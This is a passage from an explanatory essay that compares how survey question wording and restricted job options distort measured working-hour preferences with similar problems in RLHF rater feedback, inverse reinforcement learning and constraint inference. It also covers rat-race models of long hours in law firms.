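Part of the effect could come from how the researchers count answers. With an open question, they treat any difference as a wish for change, so someone who works 38.5 hours and answers "38" counts as wanting fewer. But leaving out all cuts of less than three hours still leaves 50 per cent wanting fewer hours in the main sample and 16 per cent among the filtered families.

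### Intention or attitude?

Tobsch and colleagues suggest that the two versions measure different things. People asked whether they want to reduce their hours consider whether they intend to act. When the question is how many hours they would like best, they describe an attitude and needn't compare it with their present week. Rengers and colleagues similarly suggest that the words "reduce" and "increase" may make people think of their present job, including its boss and workload, while the open question lets them imagine a different one.

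If that is right, a filter also screens out people who want shorter hours but have given up on getting them. Holst and Bringmann report research in which workers could often think of only two ways to work less, changing jobs and retiring. Such people may well answer "keep". Tobsch and colleagues admit that a filter could hide this resignation, and they leave the distinction between intention and attitude for others to test. They did not check who later asked for shorter hours, which would be the natural test.

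Another possibility is that respondents who had done the family study's interview several times had learnt that "keep" was the quickest answer. It ended the subject, while either of the other answers led to a question about what was stopping the person, and then to the question about hours.

The design cannot separate these explanations, and it isn't a proper experiment because families weren't randomly assigned to questions. The whole questionnaire changed in 2014, including the question about obstacles, and everyone in the sample had children at home. Still, the share wanting fewer hours rose by 41 points relative to the main sample in a single year, and it is hard to think of anything but the question that could have caused that rise in one group of German parents and not in the rest of the workforce.

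The filter explains only part of the difference between the two big surveys. Even parents who were asked the filter question were six times as likely as microcensus respondents to want fewer hours. Tobsch and colleagues also list two other German surveys, which cover somewhat different groups of employees. In one, which used a filter, 25 per cent wanted fewer hours. In the other, which let people either name a number or tick a box to keep their hours, 47 per cent did. The microcensus, at about 2 per cent, is an outlier even among surveys with filters. Its respondents first have to consider working more, then have to accept an explicit loss of pay, and someone else sometimes answers for them. The effects of these features may add up, but no study has varied them together.

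### Fewer hours than what?

The family study also suggests which baseline people have in mind. Tobsch and colleagues took everyone who had said they wanted fewer hours and checked whether the number they then named was in fact lower. It was lower than their actual hours for 97 to 99 per cent of them, depending on the year, but lower than their contractual hours for only 67 to 75 per cent. The pattern was reversed for people who wanted more hours. The number they named was higher than their actual hours for 82 to 89 per cent of them and higher than their contractual hours for 95 to 97 per cent.

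Tobsch and colleagues conclude that people who want fewer hours think of the hours they actually work, while people who want more think of their contracted hours. This makes sense because people who want fewer hours would like to stop working overtime, while those who want more would like the extra hours to be guaranteed and paid.

The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because much of the pattern is automatic. Most people work at least their contractual hours, so if they want fewer hours than their contract requires, they also want fewer than they work. Actual hours must therefore fit the people who want less at least as well as contractual hours do. Only the minority for whom the two baselines give different results can show which one people used. Between a quarter and a third of those who wanted fewer hours named a number at or above their contract, so they must have been thinking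 of actual hours. Of those who wanted more, 11 to 18 per cent must have been thinking of the contract. The others could have had either in mind.

Suppose the invented worker had a contract for 30 hours, worked 40 and wanted 33. She would be overemployed by seven hours relative to the hours she worked, or underemployed by three relative to her contract, and both descriptions would be accurate. In the panel's main sample of 2013, the choice of baseline alone moves the share wanting fewer hours from 61 to 31 per cent.

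### The wording of AI feedback

People who judge AI outputs need a baseline too. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this with a simulated vehicle that loses a point for every move and gains points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. People compared short stretches of its route. Some pairs have two defensible answers, because one stretch ends with more points while the other contains no bad decisions, given where the vehicle started. An algorithm that learns from these comparisons has to assume which standard people apply.

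The researchers tried to make people apply the standard that the algorithm assumes. Training people in that standard worked well, but not when they had to apply it to a new task, perhaps because that was too tiring. Changing only the question also moved choices in the intended direction, but the shift was statistically significant only for some standards and some tasks. The effect is real but less dependable than that of the German filter. It may also be smaller for chatbots, because raters usually judge a single response and the standards differ mainly over sequences of decisions.

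With chatbots, the first thing to settle is whether raters should score each response or choose between responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the largest decision in collecting such data, and notes that developers mostly train on relative judgments. The two formats needn't agree. Psychologists showed in 1971 that people sometimes choose A over B and yet give B the higher score, a finding that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think developers have neglected. In PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president, participants scored every response from 1 to 100. Someone who turns those scores into pairwise comparisons is assuming that the participants would have chosen the same way. (Even whether people's general priorities match their scores depends on how one measures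 the qualities of the responses, as Chen and Zheng found in the same data.)

Whether raters may call a tie also matters. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas, and two raters looking at the same pair gave the same verdict 44 per cent of the time and opposite verdicts 10 per cent of the time. In the remaining 46 per cent, one rater preferred one of the ideas and the other called a tie.

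If the same raters had used a form with no tie option, and those who saw a tie had tossed a coin, half of the 46 per cent would have become opposite verdicts. Added to the existing 10 per cent, that makes a third of all pairs, or more if both raters saw a tie on some pairs. People with the same opinions would have appeared to disagree three times as often. Some early developers used a scale with eight steps from one response to the other, which has no middle and so forces this kind of choice.

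### Asking the same person twice

A more basic test is whether raters agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Judgments of "slightly better" were less stable than judgments of "much better".

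Coin tosses would have produced 50 per cent. What does 68 per cent tell us? Suppose that on every pair a rater has a favourite and picks it with probability p each time. The chance of the same choice twice is

p² + (1 − p)²,

which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a difference in value of about 1.4. On this reading, people have mild but real preferences, and the reward model is right to treat their choices as noisy evidence of them.

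But suppose instead that raters have a firm favourite in 36 per cent of pairs and toss a coin in the other 64 per cent. They would then agree with themselves in 36 + 32 = 68 per cent of cases, and nearly two-thirds of the data would contain no preference. A third session wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, since both predict three identical choices 52 per cent of the time. Their predictions first differ at the fourth session, and only slightly, with this account predicting four identical choices 44 per cent of the time and the other 41 per cent. It is easier to ask raters how strong their preferences are, and the instability of the "slightly better" judgments at least rules out that every pair is alike.

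Ghafouri and colleagues centre their argument on this problem. They say that the usual statistical models cannot distinguish a weak preference from a "non-attitude", a term from 1960s research on voters for an answer that someone gives to be cooperative although they have no opinion. They expect non-attitudes mainly where developers ask about values, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral, and accept that many judgments between a clearly good and a clearly bad response are sound.

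Their evidence comes from PRISM and a dataset of harm ratings. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13 points out of 100. Some close votes would flip no matter which raters were removed, but a 13-point shift suggests that inconsistent raters lean in a particular direction, in which case collecting more of their answers will not cancel out the error.

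In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, presenting the text they had rejected as their favourite. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps. They may still have had a preference when they chose, since they were judging unfamiliar text and may just have forgotten which was which. More worrying for developers, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels before the signal in the reward model's rewards fell by half, but the standard check, how often the model predicts the preferred response, barely changed, so a developer relying on it could miss a badly weakened reward model.

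Raters aren't simply careless, though. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two responses were, and their answers were stable when they saw the same pair again later in reverse order. They gave identical pairs the highest possible score in 46 of 48 judgments. Raters can check similarity by reading the texts, but to judge which response is "better" they have to decide what counts.

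AI raters don't solve the problem either. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had language models judge the same chatbot answers three times. The most reliable of them, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 per cent of cases.

### "Is this acceptable?" and "What would be better?"

The closest equivalent to the German filter on a feedback form would be to ask whether a response is acceptable, and to ask for something better only if it isn't. None of these AI studies has compared raters who were asked this way with raters who weren't, so what follows is inference.

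The two questions are closely alike in one respect. Both set a threshold that people with a mild wish for something else won't reach. A developer who adds the question should expect fewer but bigger requests for improvement, as with the German parents. Those requests would be a poor guide to what the typical user wants changed. Selecting only strong preferences after collecting the data has a similar effect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on the "much better" judgments, which gave cleaner data but little evidence of how the models handle mild preferences.

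The threshold is also useful, because it supplies something that comparisons lack. Write t for the value at which a response is just good enough, and use the same formula as before:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V − t))).

If two responses lie 3 and 2 units above the threshold, raters accept them 95 and 88 per cent of the time. If they lie 2 and 3 units below it, raters accept them 12 and 5 per cent of the time. In a direct comparison, raters would choose the better response 73 per cent of the time in both pairs. But the threshold depends on the wording of the question. Raters will apply different thresholds when asked whether a response is "acceptable", whether it is "good enough to send", or "would you change anything?", and the German surveys suggest that the differences could be very large.

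Workers and raters are less alike in what they stand to lose by expressing dissatisfaction. A worker who says she wants fewer hours has to consider lower pay and an awkward conversation. A rater loses nothing by calling a stranger's answer unacceptable, unless the form then makes her write a better one. In that case "acceptable" is the quicker choice, as "keep" was for the German families, and the developer will overestimate how satisfied people are. A simple precaution is to make both choices take the same time to complete.

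For the same reason, a developer who changes a rating form should keep using the old version with a random subset of raters. The German families are informative only because the main sample was asked the same question in both years. Without that comparison, the jump from 16 to 53 per cent might have been mistaken for a sudden turn against long hours. The form should also state what raters are to compare a response with, and let them call a tie and say how strong their preference is. Having some raters repeat a few judgments days later takes little extra work.

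None of this yields a correction factor. Dropping the filter tripled one answer among German parents in 2014, but there is no reason to expect the same multiple from people rating chatbots. Nor should a developer simply delete unstable judgments. A person who picks the same response four times in five has still given some information about their preferences, and removing people who waver changes whose views the model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that two raters can each answer consistently while one takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other takes it to mean "comforting". Repeating the question won't expose this misunderstanding, but asking the raters what they thought "helpful" meant might.

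## How limited options distort inferred preferences

Observing people's choices avoids the problems of wording, but choices depend on the options available. A short calculation shows how wrong an observer can be when they mistake an employer's limit on hours for a worker's preference.

### Working out the error

Suppose many workers share the same tastes and choose among jobs of 20, 30 and 40 hours. They value these at V = 0, 1 and 0.5 on the scale of the logit formula, so they prefer 30 hours. But of every ten jobs, one has 20 hours, one has 30 and eight have 40.

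The logit formula sums over all the options, and here each job is an option. If a share g(h) of the jobs has h hours, the share of workers who end up with h hours is

P(h) = g(h) exp(V(h)) / Σ g(k) exp(V(k)),

where k runs over 20, 30 and 40. Taking logarithms gives

log P(h) = V(h) + log g(h) − a constant.

If an observer assumes that everyone could have had any of the three options, she leaves g out of the formula and mistakes V(h) + log g(h) for the value of h hours.

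| Hours | True value V | Share of jobs | Choices if all hours were equally available | Actual choices | Value the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10% | 18.6% | 5.9% | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 10% | 50.6% | 16.1% | 1 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 80% | 30.7% | 78.0% | 2.58 |

She gets the comparison between 20 and 30 hours right, because those jobs are equally scarce. But she puts 40 hours ahead of 30 by 1.58, when 30 is actually ahead by 0.5. The error is log 8, or 2.08, because 40-hour jobs are eight times as common as 30-hour jobs. The ranking reverses once they are just 1.65 times as common.

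More data doesn't correct the error. With 100 workers, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the lead of 40 hours over 30 runs from about 1.0 to 2.1. With 10,000 workers, it narrows to between 1.53 and 1.63. The true figure is −0.5, so the observer becomes more confident in a wrong answer as the sample grows.

Whether the mistake matters depends on how she uses the estimate. If the government pays a bonus that adds 1 to the value of 30-hour jobs, and employers keep offering the same mix, she will correctly predict that the share of workers in those jobs rises from 16 to 34 per cent, because the bonus adds the same amount to her wrong values as to the right ones. But if employers start to offer all three kinds of job in equal numbers, she will predict no change, because she assumed people already had a free choice, when the share working 40 hours would actually fall from 78 to 31 per cent.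 She will also wrongly conclude that a 40-hour week would suit these people best.

The formula assumes that each job, rather than each number of hours, has its own random term, which might represent a pleasant boss or a short commute. Eight 40-hour jobs then give a worker eight chances of finding a pleasant boss, so common hours attract more people even when every job is open to everyone. If workers cared only about hours, someone who wanted to work 30 hours would need just one 30-hour job within reach, and the eight 40-hour jobs would make no difference.

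### Job offers in models of labour supply

Labour economists mostly want to know how hours respond to pay, and limited options can distort estimates of that response too. The response looked too small in the Danish firms with uniform schedules, but Kahn and Lang (1991), in *The Effect of Hours Constraints on Labor Supply Estimates*, found the opposite. They used Canadian data on desired hours and concluded that estimates based on actual hours are too high, though they described the bias as small in their 1988 working paper. Their benchmark is itself a survey answer, so any flaw in the survey question affects it too.

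One possible reason constraints make people look more responsive to pay than they are is that well-paid jobs tend to come with long hours. Suppose everybody has the values in the table, and 80 per cent of high-wage jobs have 40 hours but only 40 per cent of low-wage jobs do, with the rest split evenly between 20 and 30. Average hours will be 37.2 in the high-wage group and 32.0 in the low-wage group. If the wage differs by 20 per cent, an economist who assumes workers choose their hours freely will estimate an elasticity of about 0.8, although pay has no effect on the hours anyone wants. The direction of the bias depends on how offers vary with pay, so knowing that workers face constraints isn't enough to tell which way the estimate is biased.

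The obvious remedy is to include the job offers in the model, as William Dickens and Shelly Lundberg did in *Hours Restrictions and Labor Supply* (1985). Each worker in their model draws a limited number of jobs with fixed hours and takes the one they like best. Dickens and Lundberg estimate the number of draws and the mix of jobs together with the workers' tastes. Free choice of hours is the special case in which the number of draws goes to infinity. With the mix in the table, a worker who draws five jobs has a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one with 30 hours, and a worker who draws 20 has an 88 per cent chance.

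Some evidence goes against the idea that people draw jobs at random and keep the best. If they did, those who like long hours should be disproportionately likely to work for employers with long hours. In Washington State they hardly are, and Lachowska and colleagues consider this difficult to explain with models like Dickens and Lundberg's.

Rolf Aaberge, Ugo Colombino and Steinar Strøm studied Italian households in the 1990s using a formula like the one above, in which the availability of jobs multiplies their attractiveness. In *Labour supply and taxation with restricted choices*, Beffy, Blundell and colleagues (2019) instead assume that a worker sees at most two offers. They show that an economist who knows either workers' preferences or the distribution of their choice sets can recover the other.

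The table's figures make both halves of this result plausible. Subtracting log g from the logarithm of each observed share recovers the true values, up to a constant. Dividing each share by exp(V) and rescaling gives the availabilities, which are 10, 10 and 80 per cent. But three shares that add up to 100 per cent contain only two independent numbers, and there are four unknowns: two differences in value and two availabilities. The shares alone therefore cannot determine all four.

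The number of offers matters as well as their mix. Suppose each worker gets two offers at random from the same pool and takes the better one. The shares become 7.6, 12.4 and 80.0 per cent, much like those in the table. An economist who corrects them by subtracting log g will correctly rank 30 hours first, but by 0.22 instead of 0.5. Even with the right availabilities, she underestimates how much people care about their hours by more than half, because a worker's two offers are often for the same hours.

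Beffy and colleagues also give conditions under which both unknowns can be recovered at once. Their method uses the fact that, after taxes and benefits, an extra hour of work pays some people more than others, and they apply it to a large sample of British mothers. The example suggests why such differences might help. If workers get two offers, a bonus for 30-hour jobs can never raise their share above 19 per cent, because 81 per cent of workers have no 30-hour offer to accept. If workers could pick from the whole market, a large enough bonus would bring nearly everyone to 30 hours. People's responses to incentives therefore contain information about their options, although real tax reforms seldom change incentives enough to reveal the upper limit.

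### Taste or constraint at 40 hours

About 30 per cent of the full-time workers in Jarosch and colleagues' German sample work exactly 40 hours. A modeller can reproduce this peak by raising V at 40, which means that people particularly like working 40 hours, or by raising g at 40, which means that employers particularly like it. Both fit the data equally well. Preferences could produce the peak if people want to work the same hours as their friends or spouse, though it is hard to believe that millions of people independently prefer 40 hours to 39 or 41.

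Machine-learning researchers face an equivalent puzzle. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who could earn 10 by taking the shortest route to a goal but always takes the second shortest, which earns 9. A point on the shortest route may be off limits, or the person may dislike passing it by slightly more than 1. Both explanations fit this behaviour perfectly, and they predict different behaviour only when conditions change. If the second route came to earn clearly less than 9, someone barred from the point would still take that route, while someone who merely disliked the point might switch to the shortest one.

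An economist could test what causes the peak at 40 hours by studying a law that made employers offer 30-hour jobs on the same terms. If the peak then shrank, employers' limited offers had been keeping some workers at 40 hours. If it didn't, the economist would learn less, because workers might prefer 40 hours or might fear that working fewer would hurt their careers.

### When a robot assumes the wrong options

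*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. For example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye. She didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

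Their robot uses the logit formula to infer what a person values, as the observer of working hours did. They sort its possible mistakes by whether it assumes too few options, too many, or a set that leaves out some the person had and adds some she lacked. They also sort them by whether the person could have chosen the best of all the options, real or imagined.

The experiments tested each kind of mistake 24 times in simulated 20-by-20 grids, where a robot has to reach a goal and some squares contain lava. The simulated person demonstrates the best route available to her. The robot infers how much she minds lava and delay, then plans its own route. Regret is how much worse that route is than the one the robot would have planned if it had known her real options.

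| Class | Options the robot assumes | Could the person have chosen the best one? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of hers, plus some she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of hers, plus some she lacked | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of hers, plus some she lacked | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of hers, plus some she lacked | No | 2.059 |

The robot's mistakes about the person's options did little harm as long as she could choose the best option. Freedman and colleagues prove that regret averages out to zero under two conditions. The person must give the same demonstration whichever set of options she has, and the robot must be as likely to assume set X when she has set Y as to assume Y when she has X. Any loss from one mix-up is then offset by an equal gain from the other, which is why the figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other.

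Hours constraints violate the first of these conditions. A constraint matters to a worker because she would choose differently without it. If she would like 30 hours but can get only 20 or 40, an observer who assumes she could have chosen any of the three makes the B2 mistake, which did modest harm on average in the grids.

B3 is far worse, and it also has a counterpart among workers. A worker who wants as few hours as possible, but can get only 40 or 48 a week, picks 40. An observer who believes she chose from 20, 30 and 40 concludes that she loves work, because she took the longest week on that list. In the grids, a person with two bad routes chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that better routes were also available to her, so it inferred that she wanted lava and delay.

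The average for B3 needs care because its worst run, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of it. The median was zero in every class, so the typical mistake about options didn't change the robot's behaviour, though a few were disastrous. The sets of options were also random. In a separate test, the person had a more natural blind spot. She considered only routes that end at the goal, because that is what "goal" suggests, while the robot also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Her omission of that one route led to a regret of 0.67.

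Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers might do better to assume too many options than too few. In the worker's case, this would add 48 hours to the observer's list. He would then see that she had turned down a longer week as well as two shorter ones, and would no longer put her at the extreme. But adding options helps only if people really had them. The observer in the first example also assumed a generous list, with 30-hour jobs as easy to get as any other, and that alone caused his error. A2 also offers little support for the advice, because a mean of −0.04 is tiny compared with the variation between runs.

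A robot can tell on its own that its list of a person's options is incomplete if the person does something that isn't on it. Freedman and colleagues propose that the robot should then fall back on some safe behaviour. Similarly, an economist whose model contains only 20, 30 and 40 hours can tell that an option is missing when someone works 25. Neither gets such a signal when the list includes options the person never had.

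### Inferring the constraint from behaviour

One can also assume the preferences and infer the constraints. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start from a known reward function and use it to predict how people would behave without constraints. Their algorithm then looks for behavior that is common in the prediction but that people never show. It adds the constraint that best explains this absence, recalculates the prediction, and repeats until another constraint would hardly improve the fit.

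Suppose an economist knows the true values in the table and observes 20 workers, none of whom works 30 hours. If they could choose freely, about half of them should work 30 hours. The chance that all 20 would avoid it is less than one in a million, so a ban on 30 hours is a very good explanation. If 30 hours is unavailable, each choice she did see also becomes twice as probable.

In the main test with people, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm had already learnt from walks without the obstacle that people prefer short routes. It detected the obstacle in the middle of the room, but missed some of the squares it covered and marked three free squares as blocked. In a simulation, the algorithm also failed to detect a ban on moving diagonally backwards, because such moves would have been rare even without the ban. Similarly, a legal limit of 70 hours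 a week would leave almost no trace in the records of people who want to work 35.

Scobee and Sastry have to restrict the kinds of ban their algorithm may consider. Otherwise the best-fitting explanation is always that everything people did not do was forbidden. They also require that nobody in the data breaks the rule. This requirement suits walls and speed limits better than the job market, where 30-hour jobs may be scarce but not impossible to find. In the first example, 16 per cent of workers have a 30-hour job, and even one such worker is enough to rule out a ban on those jobs.

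The bigger difficulty is obtaining a known reward. The researchers did this by removing the obstacle and watching people walk. For working hours, the nearest equivalent might be to observe the self-employed, who have no employer to set their hours. But their clients expect things of them, and they may have become self-employed because their tastes were unusual.

Liu, Xu and colleagues report that many combinations of preferences and constraints fit the same behaviour, so most methods take the preferences as given and learn only the constraints, while those that try to learn both need further assumptions. They describe a more promising approach, which is to compare people who want different things but face the same limits. If parents, students and ambitious lawyers all avoid 30-hour jobs, a shared obstacle is more plausible than a shared dislike. In 2024, David Lindner and colleagues turned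 this idea into a method that doesn't require knowing what anyone wants. It treats only demonstrated behaviour, or mixtures of it, as permitted. This makes the method extremely cautious, since it would treat a 30-hour week as off limits until someone was seen working one, unless a mixture of other observed weeks was equivalent.

### What behaviour cannot identify

Even a complete list of someone's options isn't enough to work out why she prefers one. Rawat and Rust consider people whose choices have later consequences, such as a worker who expects a 40-hour job to lead to a better one. Her choices show how much more she values one option than another, but that value combines the work itself with her prospects. A worker with long hours may dislike them but expect them to help her career, or she may enjoy them and expect no later benefit. As long as conditions stay the same, both explanations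 predict the same behaviour.

They use a deliberately silly estimator to show how little a good fit proves. It sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often people take it, which reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, whatever the person's real reasons. In the example of the three jobs, it gives −2.83, −1.83 and −0.25, which are the naive observer's values shifted by a constant.

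Economists usually handle this problem by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every situation, and measuring other rewards relative to it. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read novels in paid instalments. The researchers assumed that someone who stops reading gets nothing further from the book, which let them separate enjoyment of the present chapter from curiosity about the next. That assumption is reasonable for novels, but a labour economist would have less reason to set the value of not working at zero for everyone, because it depends on savings, health and who is at home. If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the data, but its predictions about new conditions can fail.

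The alternative is to watch the same person under different conditions. According to Rawat and Rust, Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to identify rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. An employer who stopped favouring long hours in promotions might provide such a contrast. A worker who had endured 40 hours for her career would cut back, while one who enjoyed them would not. The result also requires that she understand how the consequences have changed. If she doesn't believe the employer, she will keep working the same hours whether or not she enjoys them.

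The distinction has practical effects in robotics. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged creature to walk and then disabled two of its legs. The creature failed completely when it used a reward learnt by imitation, because that reward included the mechanics of four-legged walking. With a reward that separated the aim from the mechanics, it learnt to crawl. The proof that such a separation works applies only when the result of each action is certain and the reward doesn't depend on the action itself, and neither condition holds for jobs.

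The methods described so far all assume that people pursue what they want reasonably well. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann split behaviour into a reward function, which is what a person wants, and a planner, which is how she turns wants into actions. They showed that for any reward function, some planner yields the observed behaviour. A worker who always takes 40-hour jobs may want 40 hours and be good at getting them. She may want to avoid 40 hours and consistently choose the opposite of what she wants. Or she may want nothing in particular and take such jobs out of habit. Without an assumption about her planner, an observer cannot tell which is true by watching more of her behaviour, even if the observer knows every option she ever had.

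Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this doesn't work here either, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. The description of a perfectly rational person differs from that of a perfectly perverse one by only two reversed signs.

Behaviour can still teach us something about preferences. If we assume that people do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the perverse worker, and few would object to that assumption. But it doesn't settle more realistic cases. A worker may take 40 hours out of habit, or because it never occurred to her to look for anything else. Similarly, we can say that the shopper with the peanuts didn't have the cheap packet among her options, or that she did and chose badly. Her purchase is consistent with both descriptions.

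Researchers can settle one part of the problem on other grounds and infer the rest. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who clearly want to win. Its researchers could therefore treat poor choices of serve as evidence that the players had mistaken beliefs about what works. Researchers studying hours of work can't assume a common aim in this way, because what people want is what they are trying to find out.

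### Comparisons, usage logs and demonstrations

How much of this applies to AI training depends on the type of feedback. In a pairwise comparison, the two responses shown are the whole choice set, as Freedman and colleagues note, and the developer has a record of both. Differences in availability therefore don't distort the inferred values. Suppose a language model writes in three styles, which raters value at 0, 1 and 0.5 like the three working weeks, and uses the third style 80 per cent of the time. When raters compare the second and third styles, they prefer the second in 62 per cent of cases. From that rate, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the correct difference of 0.5, however often the model uses either style.

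Availability still affects precision. If both responses in each pair come from this model, 64 per cent of pairs will contain the third style twice and only 2 per cent will compare the first with the second. A developer who collects 1,000 comparisons will get about 20 between the first and second styles, too few for a reliable direct estimate. But unlike the observer of working hours, the developer can fix this by collecting more comparisons.

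The analogy with hours therefore fails at its most important point, in a way that helps the developer. But the answer a rater picks may still be poor, just as a worker may have only 40 and 48 hours to choose from. If the model never writes the kind of answer raters want, no pair will include one. The reward model will still score such an answer, by extrapolating from those raters did see.

The same bias arises when developers infer preferences from how people use an assistant. This is an inference from the studies above, none of which examines chatbot logs. Suppose an assistant gives long answers 80 per cent of the time, and its developer counts how many long and short answers people copy. Long answers could have the higher count simply because the assistant gives more of them, as happened with 40-hour jobs. Dividing each count by the number of answers of that kind the assistant gave removes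 that part of the error, provided the log includes the answers nobody copied.

Even a complete log records only the options shown on the screen. The user could also have searched the web, asked a colleague or given up, and these options differ from person to person. Someone with a deadline in ten minutes copies an answer she would otherwise have rejected. If people mostly ask for short answers when they are in a hurry, the log will make short answers look better than they are.

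Demonstrations, the example answers that developers use before the comparisons begin, have the same problem in a stronger form. People write many of these answers, and a writer with 15 minutes and no library access may produce a brief one without references. If developers infer her preferences as though she could have written anything, they will conclude that she wanted it that way. Training a model only to imitate her avoids that inference, but the model will still leave out references.

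Labour economists can rarely decide which jobs people are offered, but developers can randomly vary which answers or features users see, and record what they showed. They then know the availability of each option, and Beffy and colleagues could recover preferences from restricted choices when this was known. Developers can't randomise options outside the product or answers that no model has yet written, so they would have to ask users about those.

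## When each person's choice depends on what others do

A worker may be able to choose her own hours, but she can't choose her colleagues'. If their hours affect her too, even a complete record of her options and choices leaves out part of what she cares about. For example, in one reading of the invented worker's 40-hour week, her employer would let her work 33 hours, but a colleague who stayed at 40 would then get the promotion.

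### Two workers and a bonus

In *Labor, Leisure, and Law*, Kovvali and Masur (2025) imagine a firm with two employees. The firm promises a bonus to whichever employee works longer and deducts it from the other's pay. Suppose each employee values a short week at 3 and a long week at 2, and the bonus is worth 2. If only one works long hours, she gets 2 + 2 = 4 and her colleague gets 3 − 2 = 1. If both work the same hours, there is no bonus.

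| Her payoff | Colleague works short hours | Colleague works long hours |
|---|---|---|
| She works short hours | 3 | 1 |
| She works long hours | 4 | 2 |

She is better off by 1 if she works long hours, whatever her colleague does. The colleague is in the same position, so both work long hours and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and any bonus worth more than 1 would produce it.

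Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 1 means that about 73 per cent of such workers choose long hours. An observer who works backwards from that figure will infer that long hours are worth 1 more than short ones, which is true for each worker if her colleague's hours stay the same. But a long week for both is worth 1 less to her than a short week for both, so using the estimate to compare those shared weeks would give a difference of +1 when the correct value is −1.

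To see what the observer is missing, write u(x, y) for the worker's payoff when she works x and her colleague works y. Then

u(long, long) − u(short, short) = [u(long, long) − u(short, long)] + [u(short, long) − u(short, short)].

With the numbers above, this is −1 = 1 + (−2). The first bracket is her gain from working long hours when her colleague does. The second is the harm her colleague's long hours do her if she works short ones. She can't set her colleague's hours, so her choices don't depend on the second bracket and can't reveal it. Watching her alongside different colleagues wouldn't help, because she prefers long hours by exactly 1 whatever hours they work. She would look like someone who takes no notice of what others do.

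Other kinds of dependence are easier to detect. Kovvali and Masur point out that two employees who need to meet can do so more easily if both work nine to five. Suppose there is no bonus, but mismatched hours give each of them a payoff of 1. Each now wants to match the other's hours, and an observer who saw them with different colleagues would notice this. If they moved to short hours together, neither would have a reason to go back. In the prisoner's dilemma, both would have a reason to go back, so a union or a legal limit, for example, would have to enforce any agreement to work less.

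### The rat race

An employer may reward long hours beyond paying for them because workers know how much they mind hard work and the employer cannot see it. Akerlof (1976), in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, traced rat races to adverse selection, the problem that arises from this kind of hidden information.

Suppose a law firm pays €50 an hour and employs two kinds of junior lawyer, ordinary and committed. Under the simpler utility function used earlier, with μ = 2, the ordinary lawyers are happiest working 40 hours a week and the committed ones 45. The firm wants to promote only the committed lawyers, but it can observe only hours. Both kinds value promotion at €250 a week.

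An ordinary lawyer who works 60 hours a week instead of her ideal 40 is €250 a week worse off, which is as much as a promotion is worth to her. If the firm required fewer than 60 hours for promotion, she would gain by posing as committed, so the firm has to require 60. A committed lawyer, whose ideal is 45 hours, loses only €125 a week by working 60, so she accepts the loss to get promoted. If the firm could see who was committed, it could promote the same people at 45 hours, and each of them would be €125 a week better off. With more than two degrees of commitment, every group except the least committed has to work longer than it would like in order to stand out from the group below.

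The long hours correctly show that the committed lawyers mind work less than the others do. But an observer who took 60 hours as their ideal would overstate it by 15 hours.

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, some people in a genuine rat race may want it to continue. Suppose the firm in this story caps everyone at 45 hours. It can no longer tell the two groups apart, so it fills the same number of posts by lottery. If a fifth of the lawyers are committed, each lawyer now has a one-in-five chance of promotion, and that chance is worth €50 a week. The ordinary lawyers gain, even allowing for the slight burden of working 45 hours to stay in the lottery. The committed lawyers lose, because the race left them €125 ahead. They would welcome the cap only if they made up more than half of the group.

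### Evidence from law firms

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, examined two large law firms. Partners in such firms share their income, so a new partner who works little costs the others money. The partners therefore want to promote associates (junior lawyers) who are inclined to work very hard, and they judge this partly by the hours each associate has billed to clients. Landers and colleagues concluded that this creates a rat race in which associates work inefficiently long hours. Jarosch and colleagues cite the study as empirical confirmation, from surveys of overwork, of Akerlof's theory.

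Law firms are a good place to look for a rat race because the prize is large, only some associates win it, and the firm already records everyone's hours. Kovvali and Masur describe similar tournaments in finance, accounting and management consulting, but few nurses or warehouse workers compete for a prize like partnership. Even in law firms, associates who work long hours might be promoted simply because they bring in more money, so the use of billable hours in promotion doesn't by itself show that there is a rat race.

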